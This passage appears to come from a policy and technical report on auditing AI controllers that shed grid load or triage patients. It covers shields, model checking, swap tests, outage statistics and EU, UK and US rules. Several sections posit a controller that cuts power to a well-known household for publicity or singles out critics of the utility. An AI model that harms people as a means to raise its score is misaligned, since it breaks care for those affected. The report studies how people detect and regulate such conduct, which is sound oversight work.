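In another experiment, they trained agents in 24 randomly generated grids behind a shield that blocked forbidden moves, but updated the agents' policies only to increase reward. The agents broke no rules in training, but without the shield, their average chance of obeying the rule would have fallen below 20%. A utility whose staff can switch off the shield in an emergency should therefore check the policy both with and without it.

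Abbas has since worked with Makarova on the algorithm described earlier, which applies a duty while it improves a policy instead of checking the policy afterwards.

### Checking a policy that orders blood platelets

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied model checking to a neural network that orders platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, in a model of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Platelets last about five days, so ordering too many wastes donations, but ordering too few endangers patients. In training, the penalty for each unit of unmet demand was five times the penalty for each unit that expired.

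The full model has 1,684,220 states. Each state records the day of the week, the orders on their way and the number of units of each age. The trained policy can reach only a small fraction of these states. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, follows the policy's choice and every possible demand, and builds only the states it reaches. It needed 5,209 states to calculate the risk of running out.

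The policy had a 2.9% chance of running out of platelets within 100 days (200 steps, at two per day). Model checking the full model showed that a policy could reduce this chance to about 3 in 10 billion. No one could have learned the size of this gap from the network's average score in training.

Gross also calculated a 1.5% chance that the stock would run out without first falling below five units. At least half of the stockouts would therefore come without the low-stock warning that might prompt a manager to step in. Some of the rest may not give useful notice either, because the calculation counts any earlier dip below five as a warning, even if the stock recovered weeks before it ran out.

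COOL-MC can also alter a policy and repeat the calculation. When Gross cut the network's connections to the input for the amount of the freshest stock, the chance of running out rose more than tenfold. Cutting its connections to the input for pending orders changed nothing. A grid auditor could do the same with a district's complaint rate and see whether the outages moved. If they did, the controller was using complaints. If they did not, it might still be getting the same information from another input.

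### What a proof covers

A model checker proves that a particular policy obeys a particular written rule in a particular model. The platelet study shows how much can depend on the wording of the rule. In that study, a stockout is a state with no platelets in stock, and the model adds the overnight delivery before moving to the next state. Suppose patients need ten units one Wednesday and the bank has six. Four units of demand go unmet, but if even one unit arrives that night, the day does not count as a stockout. The penalty used in training did include unmet demand, so Gross checked a narrower rule than the one used to train the network.

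The length of the period also matters. One of the study's sample requirements is that the chance of a stockout within 200 steps be at most 5%, and the policy meets it. If the risk is the same in every 100 days, the chance of a stockout over a year is about 10%.

The model also assumes that demand varies randomly around fixed daily averages and never exceeds 20 units. It doesn't account for a surge in demand after a train crash or a flood that stops deliveries. The risk of 3 in 10 billion therefore applies only to the model, and real blood banks are probably less safe.

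A utility would face the same three problems. A rule about registered ventilator users omits everyone else, a proof that the rule holds for one winter does not show that it holds for ten, and the model used in the check, like the model used to build a shield, may contain the wrong battery life. Unlike a classical shield, the check is also valid for only one policy, so the utility would have to repeat it after any retraining.

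The number of possible states can also make checking difficult. A policy for running a blood bank may reach only a few thousand states, but a grid controller could reach far too many to list as weather and demand vary. Engineers would have to check a simplified model of the grid and then argue that the simplification had not removed the dangerous cases.

This method needs extra work to handle some prohibitions. For example, the swap test for targeting compares two sequences of events, so a rule about a single sequence cannot express it.

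### Running the swap test in a simulator

A tester can make that comparison directly by running the controller twice on each simulated shortage:

1. Freeze the controller, including its settings and any memory of past events.
2. Generate a shortage, with weather, demand, faults and a full description of every home.
3. Make a copy in which two households, or the populations of two feeders, have exchanged identities and nothing else.
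4. Run the controller on both versions with the same random numbers, so that chance does not produce a difference.
5. Record whether any home's burden changed, and investigate every case in which it did.

The simulated households need realistic identities. If every home has a blank news record, swapping two homes changes nothing, so a controller that exploits publicity will pass the test.

Random testing can also miss rare cases in which harming someone raises the controller's score. Suppose cutting off a well-known household would raise the score in one simulated shortage in 50,000. A tester who runs 10,000 random pairs has only an 18% chance of including such a shortage. It would be better to construct these cases deliberately, by putting a celebrity on a lightly loaded feeder or a persistent critic of the utility in the district where a cut lowers the score least. The tester can search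 for the worst case by changing the details of a shortage step by step to widen the difference between the two runs in a pair.

### Assurance cases

A proof, a simulation and a test of the shield each cover part of the danger. An assurance case can combine them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a grid, the main claim might be that the controller exposes nobody to more than a 1-in-10,000 risk of death in a year.

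| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The utility knows who is at risk | Comparison of the register with insurance records | People without insurance or a diagnosis |
| The policy keeps to the cap in the model | Model checking | A badly worded rule |
| The model resembles the grid | Replays of past outages | No past outage as severe as the next |
| The shield stops forbidden commands | Deliberately sending it forbidden commands | Staff switching it off |

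All four supporting claims have to hold, so setting them out together shows where more work would do the most good. If the register omits one in five ventilator users, even a perfect proof about registered users leaves the omitted users unprotected. They would benefit from a better register but not from more work on the proof.

The weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. A utility could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for ways the main claim might be false.

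### What a log has to hold

After deployment, an auditor needs enough information to reconstruct any decision that someone challenges. For each decision, the log should contain:

- the inputs as the controller received them, including errors that staff later corrected;
- the options it considered and rejected, with their scores;
- the harm it predicted from each option, and to whom;
- every action that a shield blocked or a person overrode, with the replacement and the reason;
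- the exact version of the software, its settings, the register and the random numbers it used.

If the log of the evening shortage recorded only that the small feeder lost power at 18:04, an auditor could not tell whether the controller had any other way to end the shortage. If the log also listed the option of cutting power to the large feeder, with a predicted loss of 1,000 units, and the 50% risk to the ventilator user, the auditor would know that the controller had exposed the user to that risk to save 350 units.

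Storage is not a serious obstacle. A controller that compared 1,000 options every five minutes and stored a four-byte estimate of the harm to each of 10,000 households under each option would produce about four terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

Reproducing a decision is harder than storing a record of it. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes the difficulty both to models that can respond differently to the same input and to the data, configurations and policies around them. If a utility keeps its switching commands but overwrites last winter's register, nobody can rerun last winter's decisions. A language model's written explanation can't substitute for rerunning a decision, because the model may give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice.

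The utility may not have the necessary records. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an organization with a legal duty to explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to do so. If a vendor runs the controller on its own computers, the utility needs a contract that gives it the logs and requires the vendor to keep old versions of the software. A third party should also hold a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

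### What utilities can reconstruct now

In October 2026 an expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, so it cannot establish how many utilities have the problem. Wilden also reports that AI output that nobody can audit is holding back wider use, which gives utilities a commercial reason to improve their records.

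On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The order opened an inquiry, and the commission has yet to judge whether the companies' safeguards are adequate, though *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls the inquiry an audit. The commission will also require a report twice a year, which *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes as one of the first such moves in the United States.

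The uses known so far do not include deciding who loses power. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists inspections, outage models and customer service. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* adds a system that National Grid uses to free up connection capacity for large customers. But the commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set, so it would include software that chose which feeders to cut.

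A regulator can use an inventory to decide which systems to examine. To find out whether one of them keeps cutting off the same household, the regulator also needs records of individual outages and a way to distinguish targeting from chance.

### One household cut off 25 times

Suppose a city has 10,000 households, and in each of 200 outages every household has a 5% chance of losing power. The average household loses power 10 times. One resident, who has often criticized the utility, has lost power 25 times and suspects revenge.

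If the cuts are independent, the number of households that should reach 25 by chance is

$$10{,}000 \times \sum_{k=25}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{200-k} \approx 0.26$$

A single household with 25 cuts is weak evidence of deliberate targeting, because at least one household would reach that number in about 23% of cities like this one even if the utility chose households at random.

| Times cut off | Households expected by chance |
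|---|---|
| 20 or more | 27 |
| 25 or more | 0.26 |
| 28 or more | 0.01 |

The result would be much stronger evidence if the auditor had picked this household before looking at the records. A household picked in advance has only a 1-in-38,000 chance of reaching 25 cuts, but an auditor who searches all 10,000 households is far more likely to find one that reached 25 by chance. A complaint does not count as picking a household in advance if the owner complained because of the 25 cuts.

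A search of the whole city is also unlikely to detect moderate targeting. Suppose a controller raises one household's chance of being cut off from 5% to 10%, so that it loses power 20 times on average. If the auditor investigates only households with at least 28 cuts, to keep false alarms rare, the chance of investigating this household is about 4%. If the auditor names the household in advance, 19 cuts are enough to meet a similar standard of evidence, and the chance of detection rises to about 63%. Auditors should therefore decide in advance which people a utility might have a motive to single out, such as journalists, litigants and local politicians.

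### Cuts that fall on whole feeders

In practice, cuts are correlated, because opening one switch cuts power to every household on a feeder. If the 10,000 households are split evenly among 25 feeders, the expected number of households with 25 cuts is still 0.26, but all 400 households on a feeder reach 25 cuts together. The chance that at least one feeder reaches 25 is about 1 in 1,500.

An auditor should count those 400 households as one piece of evidence, not 400, because they are all on the same unusual feeder. The anomaly is still a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about whether the utility was targeting any particular person who lives there.

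Whether households are cut independently or together can determine whether an audit detects a higher risk. Suppose 200 households in district 7 face a 6% chance of being cut instead of 5%. If they are cut independently, the auditor would expect 2,000 cuts among them and find about 2,400, an excess of more than nine standard deviations. If all 200 share a feeder, the auditor would expect 10 outages and find about 12, which could easily be chance.

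The 5% figure also has to be right for each household. If half the feeders are exempt because they serve hospitals or waterworks, the other half must face a 10% chance to shed the same load. With independent cuts, about 700 of the remaining 5,000 households would then reach 25 without any targeting. The auditor needs to calculate, from the log and the published rules, the chance $p_t$ that a household should have had of losing power in each outage $t$. If it lost power $n$ times, the excess in standard deviations is

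$$z = \frac{n - \sum_t p_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

For the critic's household, with every $p_t$ equal to 5%, this is (25 − 10)/3.08, or about 4.9. The formula assumes that one outage does not affect the chance of another. Under a rotation, a household that has just been cut off should be less likely to be cut off next time, so the critic's 25 cuts would be harder to explain.

Where utilities can switch off individual homes, the best comparison for a home is often with neighbours on the same feeder with the same medical priority. They share wiring, weather and exemptions, so if one home has 25 cuts and its neighbours about 10, those factors cannot explain the gap.

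### Harm that behaviour does not reveal

A statistical audit can show that a controller burdened someone unusually often, but not what the controller's internal model predicted about the harm, which matters if the prohibition covers intended harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can learn about those predictions from behaviour alone.

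Even with unlimited records of a system's circumstances, actions and results, an observer will find that many different internal models fit those records. This is true even if the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best action according to it, and that model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the setting where the observer watches it.

One example is a medical system that chooses whether to give a treatment. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Under one internal model, 80% of these patients do well with the treatment and 20% without it. Under another, 40% do well with it and 80% without it. Both models make the same predictions about every patient the observer has seen, so the observer cannot tell from the records whether the system will treat the new patients.

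A system's decisions are unfair by its own model if the model predicts that people would have fared differently as members of another group. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1 and people in their actual group average 0.7. The model could predict anything from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3 for the same people in the other group. Since that range always includes both zero and large differences, behaviour can never prove that a system's decisions are unfair, or nearly fair, by its own model.

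The paper's introduction makes the same claim about harm, that nobody can infer a system's view of it from behaviour alone. The theorem shows something weaker, that behaviour limits the predicted harm to a range but generally does not determine its exact value.

The two treatments discussed earlier both raised survival from 50% to 80%, but only the second killed patients who would otherwise have lived. Given only those survival rates, between 0 and 20% of patients could have died this way.

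The range can also shrink to a single figure. Suppose a ventilator user is certain to survive if the controller cuts the large feeder and has a 50% chance if it cuts the small one. Cutting the large feeder would have prevented any death caused by cutting the small one, so the expected harm of cutting the small one is exactly 0.5 deaths. A controller whose model correctly predicts those survival rates must predict that harm too. If we instead compare cutting the small feeder with a grid collapse that would also have killed the user half the time, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 deaths. Behavioural evidence is therefore most useful where the victim would otherwise have been safe, which includes some of the worst things a grid controller could do.

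These limits do not affect a swap test, because it measures the controller's actions, not its model's predictions. A regulator can enforce a ban on certain effects on people without determining what the controller "believed", but enforcing a ban on intended harm depends much more on evidence that ordinary logs do not contain.

### Experiments and access to the inside

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can draw tighter conclusions about a system if it correctly predicts the results of its actions in several settings where experimenters have fixed some variables. Knowing part of the causal structure, for example that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, can also tighten the conclusions.

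A utility can do such experiments in a simulator, for example by fixing public reaction at zero and then at a high level. The behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues is another. Passive records of ordinary evenings cannot replace these experiments.

The experimenter must also specify what has changed. Bellot and colleagues show that if a system knows that part of its environment has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision in advance. A utility planning to add household batteries across a city should test the controller on a model of the new grid, because the old logs may not predict its choices there.

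An auditor who can inspect the inside of a controller could get more direct evidence. With conventional optimization software, the auditor can read the equations and look for a term that depends on complaints. With a neural network, the auditor could look for internal values that track how newsworthy a household is, overwrite them, and check whether the outage moves to another home. If it does, the network was using that information, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

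Researchers disagree about how well this would work on a large model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argued that most neurons in a language model are readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed. Even if most neurons were readable, an auditor would still need to find the ones that mattered to a decision and test their effect. For now, a utility would be unwise to excuse a controller's failed swap test because an inspection of its network found no problem.

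### Auditors and personal data

An auditor checking for targeting needs information that many customers would rather keep private. A test for discrimination by ethnicity requires some evidence of ethnicity. A test of the per-person risk cap requires medical records, and detailed meter readings can reveal when someone is at home. A list of the utility's critics would make the statistical test much stronger, but it would be dangerous for the utility to have that list.

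Publishing only district averages protects people's privacy but hides the person an audit most needs to find. In a district of 1,000 homes with an average of 10 cuts each, one household with 25 cuts raises the average by only 0.015. Adding enough random noise to published figures to conceal any one customer has the same drawback, because it also hides a customer the controller singled out.

A better arrangement limits who can see the records and what information is shared. An independent body could hold the link between names and meter numbers, while the auditor worked with coded records of feeders, medical priority and outages. Swap tests could run on the utility's own computers, with only the number of failures and the details needed to investigate them passed on. The independent body could keep the list of critics and match it to the coded records itself, so neither the utility nor the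 auditor would see who was on it.

Coding the records does not make them anonymous. A ventilator user may be the only one on their feeder, and an outage log with times and places would identify them to any neighbour. The auditor should therefore have a legal duty of confidentiality and keep only the fields the test requires.

If a utility erases outage histories after six months, nobody can check whether it stayed within a yearly risk cap or find a household that loses power a little too often every winter. The utility could keep each person's running total of risk for as long as the cap requires and delete the minute-by-minute meter readings much sooner. The totals would be enough to enforce the cap but not to reconstruct an old decision in full, so the utility should keep the complete record of any outage in which someone died or lodged a complaint until the investigation is over.

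## What do regulators require?

An audit protects people only if somebody can make the utility act on the findings. Regulators wrote most safety rules for grids and roads to address equipment failures, so the rules handle a failed relay better than a controller that harms someone while working as designed.

### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on protective equipment working when needed. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt people, decide how far to reduce each risk, and design safety functions to achieve those reductions, such as a relay that disconnects an overheating line. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level limits the chance that the function fails when needed or, if the function is needed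 more than once a year, its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

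Suppose a shield must stop a controller from cutting off a ventilator user's power, every such cut would be fatal, and the user's risk of death is capped at one in 10,000 a year. If the controller proposes the cut once in ten years, a shield at the weakest end of SIL 3 lets through one proposal in 1,000, which just meets the cap. If the controller proposes the cut every week, the hourly figures apply. SIL 3 then permits up to 0.00088 dangerous failures a year, almost nine times the cap, so the shield must reach SIL 4. A utility can therefore use a less reliable shield if it trains its controller to propose such cuts less often.

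Failure rates suit hardware because engineers can measure how quickly parts wear out. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 recommends methods for specifying, writing and testing it, with stricter methods at higher levels. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI components into three groups: those that engineers can check with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist yet. The two bodies then drafted a fuller specification, TS 22440.

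None of this measures whether a controller's normal choices are acceptable. When the controller in the evening shortage cuts off the well-known household, every relay works and the software does what its objective rewards, so nothing has failed. IEC 61508 also defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which excludes an evening of misery without such injury or damage. The ventilator user's death does count as harm, and careful engineers could list it as a hazard of ordinary load shedding and design a safety function to prevent it.

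ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera not recognizing a pedestrian in unusual clothing. That hazard comes from a perception error, whereas a controller that exploits publicity has an accurate picture of its surroundings. Functional safety can make a prohibition reliable only after somebody has written it.

### Britain's limits on individual risk

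Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, uses a per-person cap alongside an aggregate test. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it set the upper limit on the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these figures, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

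Suppose that moving a ventilator user to a protected circuit costs £50,000 and removes the danger from power cuts for ten years, and that the utility values preventing a death at £2 million. If the user's risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, the benefit is 10 × £2 million ÷ 20,000, or £1,000, and the utility could reasonably refuse. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the benefit is still only £4,000, but the risk is above the limit, so under HSE's approach the utility must reduce it, by this means or another, unless there are exceptional reasons not to.

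HSE gave a moral reason for using both tests. The cap rests on equity, the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, while weighing costs against benefits rests on utility. HSE thought that relying on equity alone could lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and that relying on utility alone would leave out ethical considerations.

It also classed an accident that could kill 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. This rule would cover a grid collapse but not 50 deaths spread across many small outages. Only the comparison of costs and benefits would limit those deaths.

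These figures are guidelines. The legal duty, under a 1974 act, is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE developed the figures for nuclear power stations and other industrial hazards, and it usually calculates the risk to a hypothetical person with an assumed pattern of life. When a utility cuts a feeder for three hours, a typical resident is in little danger but the ventilator user is in great danger, so a utility that borrowed the limit would have to apply it to the most vulnerable person. The limits are also the same whatever a company's reason for exposing somebody to risk, so a utility could send every outage to one of its critics without exceeding them, as long as the critic's risk of death stayed below 1 in 10,000.

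### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others that it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, and AI for triaging emergency patients.

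Lawmakers put infrastructure software on the list because its "failure or malfunctioning" could endanger many people, according to *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They included triage software because it makes decisions in situations critical to life and health, according to a later passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The reason for regulating triage software therefore applies even when the software works properly, unlike the reason for regulating grid control.

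The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimizes performance in ways unrelated to safety does not qualify. The stated reason for the change is that the old definition could have classified more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. A controller that sheds load in an emergency probably qualifies, because its failure could bring down the grid.

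The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before the amendment, are narrower. They exclude software that merely improves efficiency or cost, and components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of someone's rights. On this reading, a shield that only stopped a controller from singling people out could not be a safety component, though a shield against overheated lines could.

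Under the draft, a safety component must also protect people by protecting the infrastructure itself. The amended law has no such condition, so a program that enforced a cap on the risk to a ventilator user would seem to meet the law's definition but might not meet the Commission's. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, though the law firm expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark.

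The draft also limits the infrastructure category to operators that a member state has identified as critical under a separate law. The same traffic controller could therefore be classified as high-risk in one city and be unregulated in another.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how hard it is to decide which grid software is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A system that forecasts imbalances on the grid is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability. A utility whose software ranked feeders for a person to switch off could cite these examples to argue either that the software is high-risk or that it isn't.

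For roads, the same page classifies software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyses traffic flow. One of the high-risk examples is software that gives some road users priority over others. The Commission is concerned that a malfunction could cause collisions or block ambulances. It does not discuss the drivers who wait longer when the system works.

The examples for medicine are clearer. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists AI that prioritizes patients in emergency departments without diagnosing them. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. So a nurse's power to overrule a product like TriageGO would not be enough to exempt it.

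### The Act's duties

The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. A grid controller is listed as high-risk because its failure would be dangerous, but its supplier must also examine how it affects people when it works as intended. The supplier has to consider vulnerable groups, test the system against thresholds fixed in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act does not set a maximum risk for any one person, so two suppliers could reach different judgements about the same ventilator user.

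The system must also record events automatically, and its users must keep those logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for auditing a yearly risk cap. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. If a controller were cutting off millions of homes, an operator could stop it but could not meaningfully review its choices.

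The Act exempts infrastructure safety components from the duty that would come closest to a check for targeting, which is to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. A hospital that is a public body or provides a public service must make this assessment before using triage software, identifying who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. The Act also excludes infrastructure safety components from the right to an explanation, which lets people ask what part an AI system played in a decision that significantly harmed them. A household that a grid controller cut off therefore could not use this right, although a patient whom triage software put last could.

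The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, none of which covers harm as a means or targeting in general. The closest is social scoring, which the Act defines as rating people or groups over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and bans if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. A utility that scored districts by how often residents complained and directed outages to those that complained least might break this ban. Cutting off the well-known household for publicity probably would not, because the controller can predict the public's reaction without scoring anyone's conduct.

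National law can be stricter. Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law forbids software from weighting lives by personal characteristics. Germany's triage law also limited what doctors could consider, until the Constitutional Court struck it down.

### Which dates apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

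| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for infrastructure and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
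| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Triage software that also diagnoses patients may count as a medical device, which is a regulated product, so the 2028 date could apply to it.

Older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption would cover a controller that a private utility installs in November 2027. The European Union explained that the exemption depends on the date of the first unit, so another utility could buy the same model years later and also be exempt. The regulation does not settle whether retraining a controller on new data counts as a significant change. If retraining does not count, a controller's policy could change completely without the duties applying.

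The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the result. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict and Brussels has only delayed them. Digital-rights groups such as EDRi had attacked the Commission's wider package as a retreat from existing protections. Neither complaint concerns the exemptions for infrastructure, which were in the Act from the start.

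### Automated decisions and sensitive data

European data-protection law already applies to some of these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision.

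Having a person approve a decision without reviewing it may not be enough to avoid the EU's restrictions on automated decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. The same reasoning could apply to software that ranks homes for disconnection if an operator approves the list without reading it.

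Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a power grid depends largely on how the controller cuts power. Cutting a whole feeder is hardly a decision about any one resident, but using a smart meter to cut off a selected home could be. Human review might help a household that had lost power ten times and wanted someone to find out why, but it would come too late for a ventilator user who had died in the outage. Article 22 regulates how an organization decides, so an official who read the file and knowingly approved cutting off a critic's power would comply with it.

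The 2026 amendment to the AI Act may help auditors. Organizations can now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, even in systems that are not high-risk. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They may not give other parties access to it, which could make it hard for an independent body to match ethnicity or medical records to outage logs unless that body has its own legal right to the data. The amendment does not require anyone to test for bias.

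### Grid rules and guidance in the United States

A violation of NERC's mandatory reliability standards can cost an American grid operator more than a million dollars a day. One standard requires a plan for manual load shedding that avoids, as far as possible, the circuits serving critical sites. Another requires certified human operators in the control rooms that run the high-voltage grid, so a company could not simply hand those jobs to software.

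NERC's standards exist to prevent grid collapse and do not limit the risk to any one customer. Federal law also excludes local distribution from the system they protect, so utilities and state regulators mostly decide which streets lose power. The federal energy regulator relied on a similar division of powers when it rejected most of PJM's plan for data centres. The Department of Energy's 2026 emergency orders did apply to individual sites, but the department chose those sites by type and the orders lasted days.

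NERC has so far offered advice on AI, which companies do not have to follow. It published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations that discusses how such tools could help operators and what could go wrong, including people trusting the tools too much.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advised operators to understand the risks of an AI system before installing it, keep a human responsible for decisions, monitor the system's behavior and make sure the plant can run safely if the system fails. They also warned that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. Their reasons include the risks that a model becomes less accurate as conditions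 change and that nobody can explain its outputs.

This guidance is also voluntary, and it concentrates on accidents and attacks. An operator could follow all of it and still run a controller that exploited publicity, as long as the controller was secure, accurate and supervised. A supervisor who saw only the predicted total would probably approve the controller's choice, since it had the lowest welfare loss.

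### America's rule on patient-care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scoring systems as well as AI. Since 1 May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use those traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. One of the health department's concerns was a formula for kidney function that adjusted the result for Black patients and could delay their treatment.

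Of these rules, this one comes closest to banning targeting in triage. It prohibits discriminatory tools even if they would save more lives, though it permits some uses of age and other traits that have a legitimate medical purpose. The ban covers only the listed traits, so another law would be needed to stop a hospital from giving patients lower priority because they had complained about it.

The duty to search for risky tools has a serious gap, because a tool can produce unequal results without using race as an input. SOFA, the score in many crisis plans, does not use race, and neither did the cost-predicting program that gave Black patients less help than equally ill white ones. A hospital could miss both if it searched its software for racial inputs. The general ban still applies to these tools, but someone would have to notice the unequal results first. The department considers a hospital's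 size and what the tool's developer disclosed when deciding whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable, so a small hospital whose vendor disclosed little may not have to do much.

In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent, the kind of case SOFA would raise. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity but left the duty on decision tools in place.

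### Undue preference

Laws against discrimination by utilities, which long predate rules about AI, may protect the well-known household better than any of those rules. Section 65 of New York's Public Service Law forbids a utility from subjecting any particular person or locality to an undue or unreasonable disadvantage, and many other states have similar laws. The European Union's 2019 electricity directive forbids companies that run local networks from discriminating between their users. These laws apply whether a person or a program chose which customer to disadvantage, and they do not require a malfunction, a physical injury or a protected trait.

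A regulator could well decide that cutting off a household because its hardship would make the news is an undue disadvantage. But "undue" is open to interpretation, and a utility could argue that leaving one household without power for an evening was justified because it kept a thousand homes warm. If the regulator accepted that argument, it would be doing the kind of weighing that a side constraint rules out. To prevent this, a regulator could declare in advance that a customer's fame, opinions or complaints are never an acceptable reason for an outage.
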